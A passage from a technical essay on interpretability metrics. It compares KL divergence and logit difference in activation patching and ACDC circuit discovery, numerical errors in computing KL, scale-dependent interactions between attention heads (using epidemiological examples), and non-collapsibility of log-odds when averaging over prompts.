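When the clean run gives the answer a probability near 1, KL approaches the fall in the answer's log-probability. If the answer's probability drops from 99.9% to 50% and the other tokens keep their relative proportions, KL is 0.685 and the log-probability falls by 0.692. The match is poor for small changes, though. A drop from 99% to 98% lowers the log-probability by 0.0102 but gives a KL of only 0.0031.

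### Small changes count as their square

Suppose a patch changes the logit of each token i by δ(i). The softmax then gives Q(i) = P(i) exp(δ(i)) / Σ P(j) exp(δ(j)), and substituting this into the definition gives

KL = log Σ P(i) exp(δ(i)) − Σ P(i) δ(i).

For small changes, the first term is approximately the mean of δ under the clean distribution plus half its variance. The second term subtracts the mean, which leaves

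KL ≈ ½ Σ P(i) (δ(i) − m)², where m = Σ P(i) δ(i).

KL is about half the variance of the logit changes under the clean distribution. Adding the same constant to every logit produces no variance, so the layer in Olmo that raised all tokens' logits would score zero. Small changes to the logits of tokens that were very unlikely in the clean run barely affect the score, which avoids the problem with centred logits. A head that boosts every name does score above zero, because it raises their logits relative to those of words like "the".

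The table checks the approximation on the TransformerLens sentence, where "Mary" has a clean probability of 70.07% and only Mary's logit changes.

| Fall in Mary's logit | KL | Half the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0068 | 0.0066 |
| 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 0.116 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.470 | 0.419 |
| 4 | 1.64 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 4.40 | 6.71 |

Doubling a small change roughly quadruples KL, which is why the gradient of KL is zero at the clean run. For large falls in the logit, KL grows roughly linearly, by about 0.7 for each further logit.

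Squaring increases the relative differences between components' effects. Suppose noising one head lowers Mary's logit by 0.5 and noising each of ten others lowers it by 0.1. The first head accounts for a third of the summed effects in logits but about 71% in KL. The heads rank in the same order on both scales, but a cutoff set as a share of the largest effect would drop more of them in KL.

Squaring can also change the ranking when scores are averaged over many prompts. Suppose all prompts have the same clean distribution. One head moves Mary's logit by 0.1 on every prompt, and another moves it by 0.4 on only one prompt in five. The first has the larger average effect in logits (0.1 against 0.08), but the second has about three times the average KL.

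### Sign

KL has no sign in a noising experiment, so helpful and harmful components can get similar scores. In the TransformerLens sentence, raising Mary's logit by 1 gives a KL of 0.090, and lowering it by 1 gives 0.116.

The denoising score that Zhang and Nanda use, KL(clean, corrupted) − KL(clean, patched), is negative when the patch moves the output further from the clean run. A negative score often means that the component lowers the probability of the right answer, but a patch that raises that probability can also score below zero. Suppose the right answer is "Mary", the clean run gives "Mary" 50%, "the" 30%, "them" 10% and "John" 10%, and the corrupted run swaps the probabilities of the two names. A patch that raises "Mary" from 10% to 97% and gives the other three tokens 1% each scores −0.51, because its output is further from the clean run than the corrupted output was.

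### Why automated circuit discovery adopted it

Penalising a patch for making the model too good at the task may seem perverse, but it is one of the main reasons for using KL to find circuits. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, the exact-patching search that Syed and colleagues later compared with attribution patching. ACDC starts with the full model and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the value that the edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt. It removes the edge permanently if

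KL(full model, circuit without the edge) − KL(full model, current circuit) < τ,

where τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. A lower threshold leaves a larger circuit.

KL suits this search because it works for any next-token prediction, without specified right and wrong answers. It also has its best value, zero, when the circuit behaves exactly like the model. Logit difference has no such limit, so a search that favors high values can remove the components that lower it. Conmy and colleagues found small circuits for the John and Mary task with a logit difference above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model.

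The search could instead try to match the circuit's logit difference to the model's, but this proved unstable. During one run of an early version, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. Whether removing a component brings the circuit closer to the model then depends on whether the circuit's logit difference is above or below the model's at that moment, and so on the order in which the search visits the edges.

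The table shows how well ACDC recovered circuits that researchers had already found by hand. It gives the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for guessing.

| Task | Task's own metric | ACDC with KL | ACDC with own metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | Logit difference | 0.869 | 0.589 |
| Later year | Probability difference | 0.853 | 0.461 |
| Python documentation | Logit difference | 0.982 | 0.972 |

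KL's advantage in the first row is surprising because Wang and colleagues used logit difference to find that circuit. But a gradient-based method in the same comparison did slightly better with the task's own metric than with KL on all three tasks. Conmy and colleagues also acknowledge that the hand-made circuits are an imperfect ground truth. They call KL the "least flawed" of the metrics they tried, which seems about right.

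Logit difference and KL also conflict in later circuits. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) compares circuits from four methods on an indirect object task in GPT-2. The DiscoGP circuit had the highest logit difference, 8.75, but the worst KL, 6.69, though its accuracy was still 93.1%. The circuit with the best KL, 0.17, had a logit difference of 3.62 and an accuracy of 95.2%. Haider and colleagues train their own circuits on KL plus a penalty that disappears once the right answer leads the wrong one by a set margin, so the penalty doesn't reward a larger lead.

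The drawback of KL is that it also measures changes unrelated to the task. A head that only affects the choice between "the" and "them" can be included in a circuit for choosing between Mary and John. Zhang and Nanda prefer logit difference for this reason, but still consider KL reasonable for finding circuits.

ACDC's results on the negative name movers show a benefit and a drawback of KL. The search did not find these heads at any threshold with logit difference, but it could with KL, because removing a harmful head also changes the output. At a KL threshold of 0.0575, ACDC still returned only nine heads, all from the published circuit and none of them negative. The negative heads appeared at a threshold of about 0.004, in a circuit of 443 edges that also contained many heads missing from the published one, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Some of those may be real parts of the mechanism that the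 original researchers missed, and others may only affect unrelated tokens, but KL alone can't distinguish them.

### When the arithmetic fails

Most edges in a model barely affect the output on any one task, so their KL scores are tiny, and computers are bad at calculating tiny KL values. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and a patch changes these to 0.5001 and 0.4999. The KL is

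0.5 × log(0.5/0.5001) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4999) = −0.00009999 + 0.00010001 = 0.00000002.

The two terms are thousands of times larger than the result and almost cancel. FP32, a standard number format, keeps about seven significant digits. Near −0.69, the log-probability of each token here, the values it can store are about 0.00000006 apart, which is three times the true KL. The computed score may therefore be zero, negative or several times too large. FP16 keeps only about three digits, so the problem starts at much larger scores.

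*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang et al., 2026) measures these errors in PyTorch. Users have reported negative KL values since 2019, and the usual advice is to set them to zero. This hides the most obvious errors but leaves inaccurate positive values unchanged. Switching to a more precise format after the softmax doesn't help either, because the log-probabilities have already lost precision.

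Their remedy starts from the logits and uses a different formula. With w(i) = log(P(i)/Q(i)), the same divergence equals

KL = Σ Q(i) × [w(i) exp(w(i)) − exp(w(i)) + 1].

Every term is now zero or positive, so the terms no longer cancel one another. For small w(i) the bracket is about w(i)²/2, and when w(i) is near zero the code has to use a series to evaluate the bracket accurately.

Yang and colleagues then scored the edges of several models by noising them one at a time with auto-circuit, a library for circuit discovery. They compared the library's scores with the KL computed from the same stored logits in FP64, a much more precise format. In the table, a score is wrong if it is negative or more than 10% off the FP64 value. Spearman correlation measures how well the two rankings of all edges agree, and is 1 if the order is identical. The last column gives the share of the top 1,000 edges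 by FP64 score that are also in the library's top 1,000. BF16 is another half-size format.

| Task and model | Format | Wrong scores | Spearman correlation | Top 1,000 recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary, GPT-2 small | FP32 | 19.3% | 1.00 | 100% |
| | FP16 | 81.4% | 0.74 | 96.3% |
| | BF16 | 2.5% | 0.99 | 84.9% |
| Later year, GPT-2 small | FP32 | 45.8% | 0.97 | 100% |
| | FP16 | 6.8% | 0.95 | 69.8% |
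| Python documentation, small attention-only model | FP32 | 2.4% | 1.00 | 100% |
| | FP16 | 54.2% | 0.98 | 95.9% |
| John and Mary, GPT-2 medium | FP32 | 58.8% | 0.94 | 100% |
| | FP16 | 81.1% | 0.47 | 37.5% |

In FP32, many KL scores are wrong, but the important edges are still ranked correctly. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, no score above 10⁻⁶ was wrong, while at least 97% of those below 10⁻⁸ were. By the variance formula, a KL of 10⁻⁶ corresponds to logit changes with a standard deviation of about 0.0014, so the edges with wrong scores have too little effect for anyone to include them in a circuit. Compared with exact scores, FP32 scores would select 84 of the 32,477 edges differently at a threshold of 10⁻⁶ and none differently at 10⁻⁴.

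The FP16 rows show that the share of wrong scores poorly predicts how accurate the ranking is. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, 81.4% of the scores were wrong, but the library recovered 96.3% of the top 1,000 edges. On the later-year task, 6.8% were wrong, but the library recovered only 69.8% of the top edges. The typical error there was about 3%, too small to count as wrong but large enough to swap edges with similar scores. The Spearman correlation of 0.95 doesn't reflect this loss because most of the edges it covers are far from the top.

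KL estimates can have the wrong sign and still rank components mostly correctly. Yang and colleagues also ranked the 28 layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by the KL from storing one layer at a time in 8 bits. In FP16, PyTorch's standard function gave a negative average for 24 of the layers but put only 19 of the 378 pairs of layers in the wrong order. In FP32, it made no ranking errors.

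Rounding can also make a KL score infinite, when the patched run gives a token a probability so small that the computer stores it as zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports this problem with Pythia-160M.

A better formula doesn't make a ranking reliable if the model runs in FP16. For the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, with KL computed exactly, the median score was 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ when the model ran in FP16 and 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ when it ran in FP32, so most of the FP16 scores were rounding noise from the model's own calculations. The FP16 and FP32 rankings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.63, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.39. The better formula also made little difference to a full ACDC search in half precision, where each removal affects all later ones. At most 3.3% more edges agreed with the FP32 circuit. For ranking weak edges by KL, running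 the model in FP32 therefore matters more than the choice of formula.

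## Interaction between components depends on the scale

Ranking components one at a time doesn't show whether two of them work together. To find out, researchers change both at once and compare the joint effect with the sum of the two separate effects. If these differ, the components interact. But the result depends on the scale, so the same pair can look cooperative on one scale and independent or redundant on another. Epidemiologists have studied this problem for decades, because they often need to know whether two causes of a disease are worse in combination.

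### Smoking and asbestos

VanderWeele and Knol, in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, start with data from 1986 on the risk of lung cancer.

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.0011 | 0.0067 |
| Smokers | 0.0095 | 0.0450 |

Let p11 be the risk with both exposures, p10 the risk with smoking alone, p01 the risk with asbestos alone, and p00 the risk with neither. On the difference scale, the interaction is the joint effect minus the two separate effects:

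(p11 − p00) − (p10 − p00) − (p01 − p00) = p11 − p10 − p01 + p00 = 0.0299

Together, the two exposures therefore cause about 30 more cases per 1,000 people than the sum of their separate effects. On the ratio scale, smoking alone multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1. Without interaction, the two together would multiply it by the product, about 53. They multiply it by 40.9 instead, so the ratio measure of interaction is 0.78, below the no-interaction value of 1.

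If both exposures have an effect, there must be an interaction on at least one of these scales. No interaction on the difference scale means that p11 = p10 + p01 − p00, and no interaction on the ratio scale means that p11 = p10 × p01 / p00. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

(p10 − p00) × (p01 − p00) = 0.

One of the brackets must be zero, so one of the exposures has no effect. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that finding an interaction on some scale is not very interesting, since it only means that both exposures have an effect.

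Some interactions have the same sign on both scales. In a study of diarrhoeal disease that they cite, rotavirus alone multiplied the risk by 2.63 and the parasite Giardia alone by 1.13. The two together multiplied it by 10.72, which is more than the 2.76 expected if the effects had added and the 2.97 expected if they had multiplied.

### Two heads that each add 2

The ratio scale is equivalent to the log-probability scale, since the logarithm of a ratio is a difference in logarithms. In the lung cancer data, the interaction is log(0.78), or −0.25, on the log-probability scale.

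The same arithmetic applies to attention heads. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the answer's log-odds, whether or not the other is present. The table shows the results for three values of the baseline, the log-odds with both heads removed.

| Baseline log-odds | Probability with neither, one and both heads | Interaction in log-odds | Interaction in log-probability | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
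| −4 | 0.018, 0.119, 0.500 | 0 | −0.457 | +0.280 |
| −2 | 0.119, 0.500, 0.881 | 0 | −0.868 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500, 0.881, 0.982 | 0 | −0.457 | −0.280 |

Measured in probability, the heads look cooperative on the first prompt, independent on the second and redundant on the third, although they do the same thing each time. Probability is most sensitive when the log-odds are 0, so the second head adds more than the first in the top row and less in the bottom row. Log-probability flattens as the log-odds rise, so two heads that push the log-odds in the same direction by fixed amounts always look redundant on that scale.

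A similar contrast appears in real data on friendships among school pupils. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (Gotthardt and Steglich, 2026) examines two influences on whether one pupil names another as a friend: whether the other pupil returns the friendship, and whether they have friends in common. In probability, the two influences reinforced each other when pupils formed new friendships, but partly substituted for each other when pupils kept existing ones. The model's coefficients, which are on a logit-type scale, don't show this contrast. The contrast matches the pattern in the table if a new friendship starts from a low probability and an existing one from a high probability.

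KL divergence also distorts interactions. For small changes, it is about half the variance of the logit changes, so the interaction between two noised components is about the covariance of their logit changes. Two heads that push the logits in the same direction therefore appear to amplify each other. In the TransformerLens sentence, if noising one head lowers Mary's logit by 0.5, the KL is 0.028. Noising two such heads gives 0.116, about twice the sum of their separate KLs, even though their effects on the logit add.

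Log-odds can also create an interaction when heads act on competing tokens. If "Mary", "John" and "the" are equally likely, and two heads each lower John's logit by 1, the interaction is −0.19 in Mary's log-odds but zero in the logit difference between Mary and John. In real models, effects often don't add even in logit difference, because later components respond to the change.

### Interactions that no rescaling removes

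Psychologists have the same difficulty when they measure how often people respond in a certain way. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that a response probability is only interesting for what it reflects about some underlying quantity, so researchers must specify how one maps onto the other before drawing conclusions. Garcia Marques et al. (2014) credit Loftus with introducing psychology to the distinction between interpretable and inherently ambiguous interactions. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* warns that interactions can appear or disappear on scales with floors and ceilings, and a token's probability is such a scale.

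*Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome scale makes the effects additive. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) simulates 1,000 values of y, where log y is the sum of two variables and noise. A regression of log y on the two variables finds no significant interaction (p = 0.57), but a regression of y on them finds one.

For two components on a single prompt, we can tell from the order of the four outputs whether an interaction is removable. Suppose each component raises the answer's log-odds whether or not the other is present. The output is then lowest with neither component and highest with both. We can choose an increasing function that maps the four outputs to 0, 1, 2 and 3, or to 0, 1, 1 and 2 if the components have equal effects on their own. The interaction on that scale is 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0 or 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.

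Suppose component A raises the output when B is absent and lowers it when B is present. This is called a crossover interaction, and no increasing scale can remove it. An increasing scale preserves the order of any two outputs, so A's effect stays positive without B and negative with B, and the two effects can never be equal. VanderWeele and Knol give an example from a breast cancer trial, in which patients under 50 with low progesterone receptor levels did better on the treatment without tamoxifen, while all the other groups did better on the treatment with it.

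In a borderline case, A has an effect only when B is present. For instance, some genetic variants seem to affect the risk of lung cancer in smokers but not in non-smokers. This kind of interaction is also present on every strictly increasing scale, since an effect of zero stays zero.

Being able to remove an interaction by changing the scale isn't a reason to do it. *Interpretation of interaction* points out that a cube root might make effects additive but would be a poor basis for interpretation unless the outcome was a volume. Similarly, a transformation chosen to make the effects of one pair of heads additive would probably not work for another pair. Interpretability researchers have an advantage over psychologists because they know exactly how the softmax turns logits into probabilities. Components also add their outputs to the residual stream, which is a reason to start with logits regardless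 of which pair is being studied.

### AND and OR arrangements

Heimersheim and Nanda compare noising with denoising in a toy case where the model needs either both components A and B (AND) or at least one of them (OR). A later head that depends on an earlier one is like an AND, and a head with a backup is like an OR. If we score the behaviour as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for AND and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR. Each component has no effect when the other is absent (for AND) or present (for OR), so the interaction has the same sign on every increasing scale.

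Real components are rarely such perfect gates. Suppose that the log-odds are −4 with neither head, −3.9 with either one alone, and 2 with both. The interaction is +5.8 in log-odds, +3.70 in log-probability and +0.86 in probability. Because each head always helps a little, some change of scale could remove the interaction, but its curve would have to be very strange. Checking whether the interaction has the same sign on the usual scales is more useful than asking whether any possible scale could change it.

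The sign of the interaction is easy to misread because it has opposite meanings when researchers restore components and when they remove them. In an AND arrangement, restoring both parts achieves more than the sum of the separate effects, but removing both does less damage than the sum, because removing either one already does all the damage. If a joint ablation does more damage than the separate ablations combined, the components are in something like an OR arrangement. Gong and colleagues found this with the backup name movers in GPT-2 small.

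AND and OR arrangements also explain why noising and denoising can rank the same components differently. Suppose A and B together control 4 units of log-odds, and a third head, D, always adds 2. The table gives the effect of patching A or D alone.

| Arrangement of A and B | Denoising A | Denoising D | Noising A | Noising D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | +2 | −4 | −2 |
| OR | +4 | +2 | 0 | −2 |

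In the AND arrangement, D comes first when we denoise and A when we noise. In the OR arrangement, it is the other way around. No change of scale can reconcile these rankings. If the effects of all three heads added up on some increasing scale, restoring the heads one at a time and removing them one at a time would give the same order on any single prompt, because both orders would depend only on how much each head adds. When the two orders differ, at least some of the interaction is not removable.

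A component's position in the network also affects its ranking. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer recognises the combination and raises the logit for "Prize". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. A denoising ranking can therefore favour late components over the earlier ones they depend on.

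### Counting response types

Averages can hide AND and OR arrangements, since a pair of components might work one way on some prompts and differently on others. In epidemiology, the corresponding question is whether there are people who would get a disease if they had both exposures but not if they had only one. VanderWeele and Knol call this a sufficient-cause interaction. No one can observe it directly, because each person has only one of the four combinations of exposures. But if the groups are otherwise comparable, such people must exist whenever

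p11 − p10 − p01 > 0.

This can be proved by counting the people who would get the disease with both exposures. Each of them would also get it with the first alone, would also get it with the second alone, or needs both. The first two groups make up at most p10 + p01 of the population, so at least p11 − p10 − p01 must need both. For lung cancer, that is 0.0450 − 0.0095 − 0.0067 = 0.0288. If smokers and asbestos workers are otherwise comparable to everyone else, at least 2.88% of people would get lung cancer with both exposures but not with just one.

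This test is stricter than the ordinary test for positive interaction on the difference scale, which adds p00 back in. The ordinary test is enough only if neither exposure ever protects anyone. That is plausible for smoking and lung cancer, but researchers can't verify it from the data.

In a neural network, researchers can measure all of this directly instead of inferring it. They can run the same prompt four times, with both heads, with each head alone and with neither, and record whether the model gets the answer right. Suppose they do this for 100 prompts.

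| Response type | Prompts | Right with neither | Right with A only | Right with B only | Right with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both heads | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Needs either head | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Always right | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always wrong | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Calculated from the totals alone, the interaction is 60 − 30 − 30 + 10, or +10 prompts. This is the 30 AND prompts minus the 20 OR prompts, so the two kinds mostly cancel out. The sufficient-cause test gives 60 − 30 − 30 = 0, which is inconclusive. Running every prompt under all four conditions reveals all 30 AND prompts. It also shows whether a head ever turns a right answer into a wrong one, which epidemiologists can only assume doesn't happen.

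Even a complete count doesn't establish that the heads depend on each other, because the threshold between a wrong and a right answer can produce an AND or an OR from heads whose effects simply add. Suppose the right name is 3 logits behind the wrong one with both heads removed, and each head improves its position by 2. The right name is still 1 behind with one head and 1 ahead with both, so the prompt counts as an AND. If the right name starts only 1 logit behind, either head is enough to put it ahead, and the prompt counts as an OR.

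VanderWeele and Knol warn of a similar problem in medicine. A disease might develop in two independent stages, each with a probability of 1%. One exposure raises the probability of the first stage to 2%, and another raises the second to 5%. The risk of disease is 0.01% with neither exposure, 0.02% or 0.05% with one, and 0.10% with both. The sufficient-cause test is positive, at 0.03%, even though neither exposure changes what the other does. There is no interaction on the ratio scale. For a network, it therefore makes sense to save both the logit difference and whether the answer was right for each of the four runs.

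### Patching several layers at once

Some patching experiments measure joint effects without testing for interaction. One example is sliding-window patching, the method by which Zhang and Nanda restored several neighbouring MLP layers at a time in their factual recall experiments. They also patched each layer separately and added up the effects over the same window. In GPT-2 XL, with Gaussian noise and effects measured in probability, the joint patch had the higher peak:

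| Layers in the window | Peak of joint patch ÷ peak of summed single-layer effects |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

They suggest two possible reasons. Patching a whole window may block corrupted information that would otherwise flow between its layers, or the layers may jointly perform a step that none of them can do alone.

The probability scale could produce ratios like these even if the layers didn't interact. Suppose the answer starts at log-odds of −3 and restoring each layer adds 0.3. Restoring one layer raises the probability by 0.0155, so the effects of restoring five layers separately add up to 0.078. Restoring all five together takes the log-odds to −1.5 and raises the probability by 0.135, which is 1.74 times the sum. With three layers, the ratio is 1.32. On the log-odds scale, the ratio is exactly 1 for any number of layers.

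It therefore matters more whether the excess survives in logit difference, which Zhang and Nanda also tested. They report that the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher across combinations of window size, scale and type of corruption. This suggests that at least some of the excess remains in logit difference, where the softmax can't cause it. But "typically" allows for exceptions, and they give separate ratios only for probability, so it isn't clear how much of the 40% to 75% comes from the scale. Their advice to patch single layers first, and to use windows only when the single effects are small, is sensible either way.

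### "Synergistic" heads in GPT-2

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that one signed number per pair of components can't distinguish unique, redundant and synergistic contributions.

Their main example has three binary inputs and an output of 1 when an odd number of them are 1. When the third input is 0, the interaction between the other two is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. When the third input is 1, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +2. Averaging the interaction over the third input gives a score of zero, although the output depends on all three inputs. The argument holds on any increasing scale because this is a crossover interaction, in which each input reverses the effect of the others.

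They then applied their method to ten attention heads in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task. They ran the model with all 1,024 combinations of intact and mean-ablated heads, and scored each combination by its average logit difference over 30 prompts. They repeated this with five sets of prompts. For each head, they measured the gain in logit difference from restoring it under every combination of the other nine heads. "Synergy" is the head's largest gain minus its gain when the other nine are all ablated. "Redundancy" is its gain when the other nine are all ablated minus its smallest gain.

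| Head | Gain with other nine ablated | Smallest gain | Largest gain | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 | 0.467 | 0.320 | 1.815 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
| 10.0 | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.783 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 9.9 | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.534 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| 4.11 | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.441 | 0.021 | 0.461 |
| 9.6 | 0.153 | −1.214 | 0.191 | 1.368 | 0.038 |

Logit difference is a good scale here because it rules out softmax saturation as the source of the synergy. Normalisation and the responses of later components could still contribute to it. Aghilar and colleagues report results on no other output scale for this experiment, so we don't know how many of the labels would change if effects were measured in probability.

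Some of these interactions look more robust to a change of scale than others. Restoring head 10.0 or head 9.6 lowers the logit difference in one context and raises it in another. On a single prompt, no increasing rescaling of the logit difference could remove such a reversal. Over 30 prompts it might, because another scale would weight the prompts differently. Head 8.6 has the highest synergy of the ten, but restoring it raises the logit difference in every context, so its synergy might shrink or vanish on another scale.

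The scores also describe extremes, since synergy depends on only two of each head's 512 possible contexts. It can't be negative, because the maximum is taken over a set that includes the context with all nine other heads ablated. A head whose effects are nearly additive in 511 contexts can still get a high synergy score from the remaining one.

The claim that heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11 are nearly invisible to ordinary patching is too strong. It rests on a single-head score measured by restoring one head while the other nine are ablated, an unusually harsh baseline. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first subject and the answer and patched one head at a time, they detected 10.0 and 9.9 using logit difference.

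The results for pairs are easier to interpret. For each pair, Aghilar and colleagues calculated the same interaction as in the lung cancer example, but in logit difference, and took the largest positive and largest negative values over all contexts of the other eight heads. Induction head 5.5 helps to detect the repeated name, and the four S-inhibition heads use that information to steer the name movers away from that name. Head 5.5 had an average synergy of 0.383 and an average redundancy of 0.003 with these four heads, which fits an AND arrangement, in which later heads depend on an earlier one. Head 5.5 and head 3.0, which also detects the repetition, had a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy, as we would expect from an OR arrangement.

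Other parts of the analysis are less convincing. The paper describes pairs of heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but its figures for the ten heads show more synergy than redundancy among name movers (0.272 against 0.165) and S-inhibition heads (0.200 against 0.039). In the larger analysis of 26 heads, the average synergy of the same six S-inhibition pairs fell to 0.148. Synergy is a maximum over contexts, so on the same prompts it can't fall when the search covers more contexts. The larger analysis therefore probably sampled only some of the 67 million combinations.

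The ten-head experiment took about 21 minutes on a single CPU. Also scoring the same 1,024 combinations in probability and log-probability would show for which pairs of heads the interaction has the same sign on each scale.

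## Averaging over prompts and non-collapsibility

To get one number per component from many prompts, a researcher can compute the effect on each prompt and average the effects, or average the model's probabilities over the prompts first and compute a single effect from the averages. On the log-odds scale, these two procedures give different answers even when the component has the same effect on every prompt. Epidemiologists call this non-collapsibility and have spent decades distinguishing it from confounding, which it resembles.

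### Two groups of patients

*Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference* (Greenland, Robins and Pearl, 1999) gives an example with 2,000 hypothetical people. Half of them are more likely than the rest to respond, whether or not they get the treatment.

| Group | Response if treated | Response if untreated | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelier to respond (1,000) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.67 |
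| Less likely to respond (1,000) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.67 |
| Everyone | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.25 |

The treatment multiplies the odds of a response by 2.67 in each group but by only 2.25 when the groups are pooled. The difference in probability is 0.2 in all three rows. Greenland and colleagues call a measure strictly collapsible if, whenever it has the same value in every group, it also has that value in the pooled population.

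Confounding can't explain the drop to 2.25. It occurs when the untreated people in a comparison differ from what the treated people would have been like without treatment, and here both columns describe the same 2,000 people. A comparison can also be confounded even when the pooled odds ratio matches the ratio in each group. Suppose the researchers treat all 2,000 people and compare them with an untreated population that has 1,000 people in the likelier group and 1,500 in the other. The pooled odds ratio is now 2.67, the same as in each group, but the true effect on the treated population is still 2.25, so the comparison is confounded.

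A looser definition allows the effect to vary between groups. In *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2019) call a measure collapsible if the pooled effect is always some weighted average of the group effects. For the risk difference, the weights are the groups' shares of the population. For the risk ratio, they are the groups' shares of the people who would have had the outcome without treatment. No weights work for the odds ratio. In their example, a drug raises the risk of an outcome from 50% to 75% in men and from 25% to 50% in women, an odds ratio of 3 in both groups. If a quarter of the population are men, the pooled odds ratio is 2.83, but any weighted average of 3 and 3 is 3. Didelez and Stensrud stress in *On the logic of collapsibility for causal effect measures* that this is a mathematical property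 of the odds ratio and does not depend on whether there is confounding.

Patching experiments avoid this kind of confounding because the researcher runs the same prompts with and without the change, but they are still subject to non-collapsibility.

### Straight and curved contours

The reason is easiest to see in a diagram. *Rothman diagrams* (Kenah, 2025) plots each group as a point, with its untreated risk on the horizontal axis and its treated risk on the vertical axis. A contour line connects the points where a measure has the same value. The contours are parallel diagonal lines for the risk difference and straight lines through the origin for the risk ratio. For the odds ratio, they are curves that bow away from the diagonal, except the contour for no treatment effect, which is the diagonal itself.

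Pooling two groups averages their untreated risks and their treated risks with the same weights, so the pooled point lies on the straight segment between the two groups' points. If both groups are on the same straight contour, the pooled point is on it too, and the measure keeps its value. When two groups share a curved contour of the odds ratio, the segment passes inside the curve, where the odds ratio is closer to 1. A measure is therefore collapsible, in the strict sense, exactly when all its contours are straight.

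Kenah applies this to a study of women in Newcastle, England, whom researchers surveyed in the early 1970s and followed up 20 years later. In the raw totals, 24% of smokers and 31% of non-smokers had died, an odds ratio of 0.68, as if smoking protected them. This is due to confounding, because the older women smoked less and were much more likely to die. A model that assumes the same odds ratio for women under 65 and for older women estimates it at 1.537, and the data are compatible with that assumption. Kenah then removes the confounding by giving smokers and non-smokers the same mix of ages. The pooled odds ratio is still below 1.537 for every mixture of the two age groups, and it falls as low as 1.229 when 48.4% of the women are under 65. With four age groups, the common odds ratio is 1.514 and the pooled value can fall to about 1.105.

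The loss is small unless the groups' baseline risks are far apart and the effect is large. Both conditions are common in patching experiments.

### From patients to prompts

Suppose an answer's log-odds are −3 on one prompt and 3 on another, and a patch raises both by 2. The probabilities rise from 0.047 to 0.269 and from 0.953 to 0.993, so the mean probability rises from 0.500 to 0.631. The table compares the mean of the two effects with the effect computed from the mean probabilities.

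| Scale | Effect on the prompt at −3 | Effect on the prompt at 3 | Mean of the two effects | Effect computed from mean probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0.537 |
| Log-probability | 1.735 | 0.042 | 0.889 | 0.233 |
| Probability | 0.222 | 0.041 | 0.131 | 0.131 |

The log-odds of the mean probability rise by only 0.54, about a quarter of the rise on each prompt. In Kenah's diagram, both prompts lie on a contour where an untreated risk of 0.5 corresponds to a treated risk of 0.881. The midpoint between the prompts also has an untreated risk of 0.5, but its treated risk is only 0.631.

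The log-probability row shows that a collapsible measure still needs the right weights. The patch multiplies the answer's probability by 5.67 on one prompt and by 1.04 on the other, and it multiplies the mean probability by 1.26. This is the average of the two ratios using Huitfeldt and colleagues' weights, which are proportional to the baseline probabilities. The prompt on which the model was already confident therefore gets 95% of the weight. An ordinary average of log-probability effects weights the two prompts equally.

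Both figures in the log-odds row are correct. The mean of 2 describes how far the component moves the log-odds on an average prompt, and the pooled figure of 0.54 describes the model's behaviour over the prompts as a whole. If we sampled one answer to each of many such prompts, the share of right answers would rise from 50% to 63%, and its odds would rise by a factor of 1.7, not 7.4. Greenland and colleagues make the same point about patients, and see no bias in the pooled odds ratio as long as nobody reads it as the effect on an individual.

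This choice doesn't arise when a study averages changes in probability, because the average change equals the change in the average probability. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), for example, patches attention heads in prompts that ask for antonyms and other related words, and ranks the heads by the average change in the expected answer's probability.

Pooling also does little harm if the answer is unlikely on every prompt, both before and after the patch. Odds are then almost the same as probabilities, and probability ratios are collapsible. If the baseline log-odds on two prompts are −8 and −5 and a patch raises both by 2, the pooled log-odds rise by 1.98. Denoising experiments often come close to this case.

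### What pooling does to a ranking

On a fixed set of prompts, pooled log-odds don't give a new ranking. The pooled effect is

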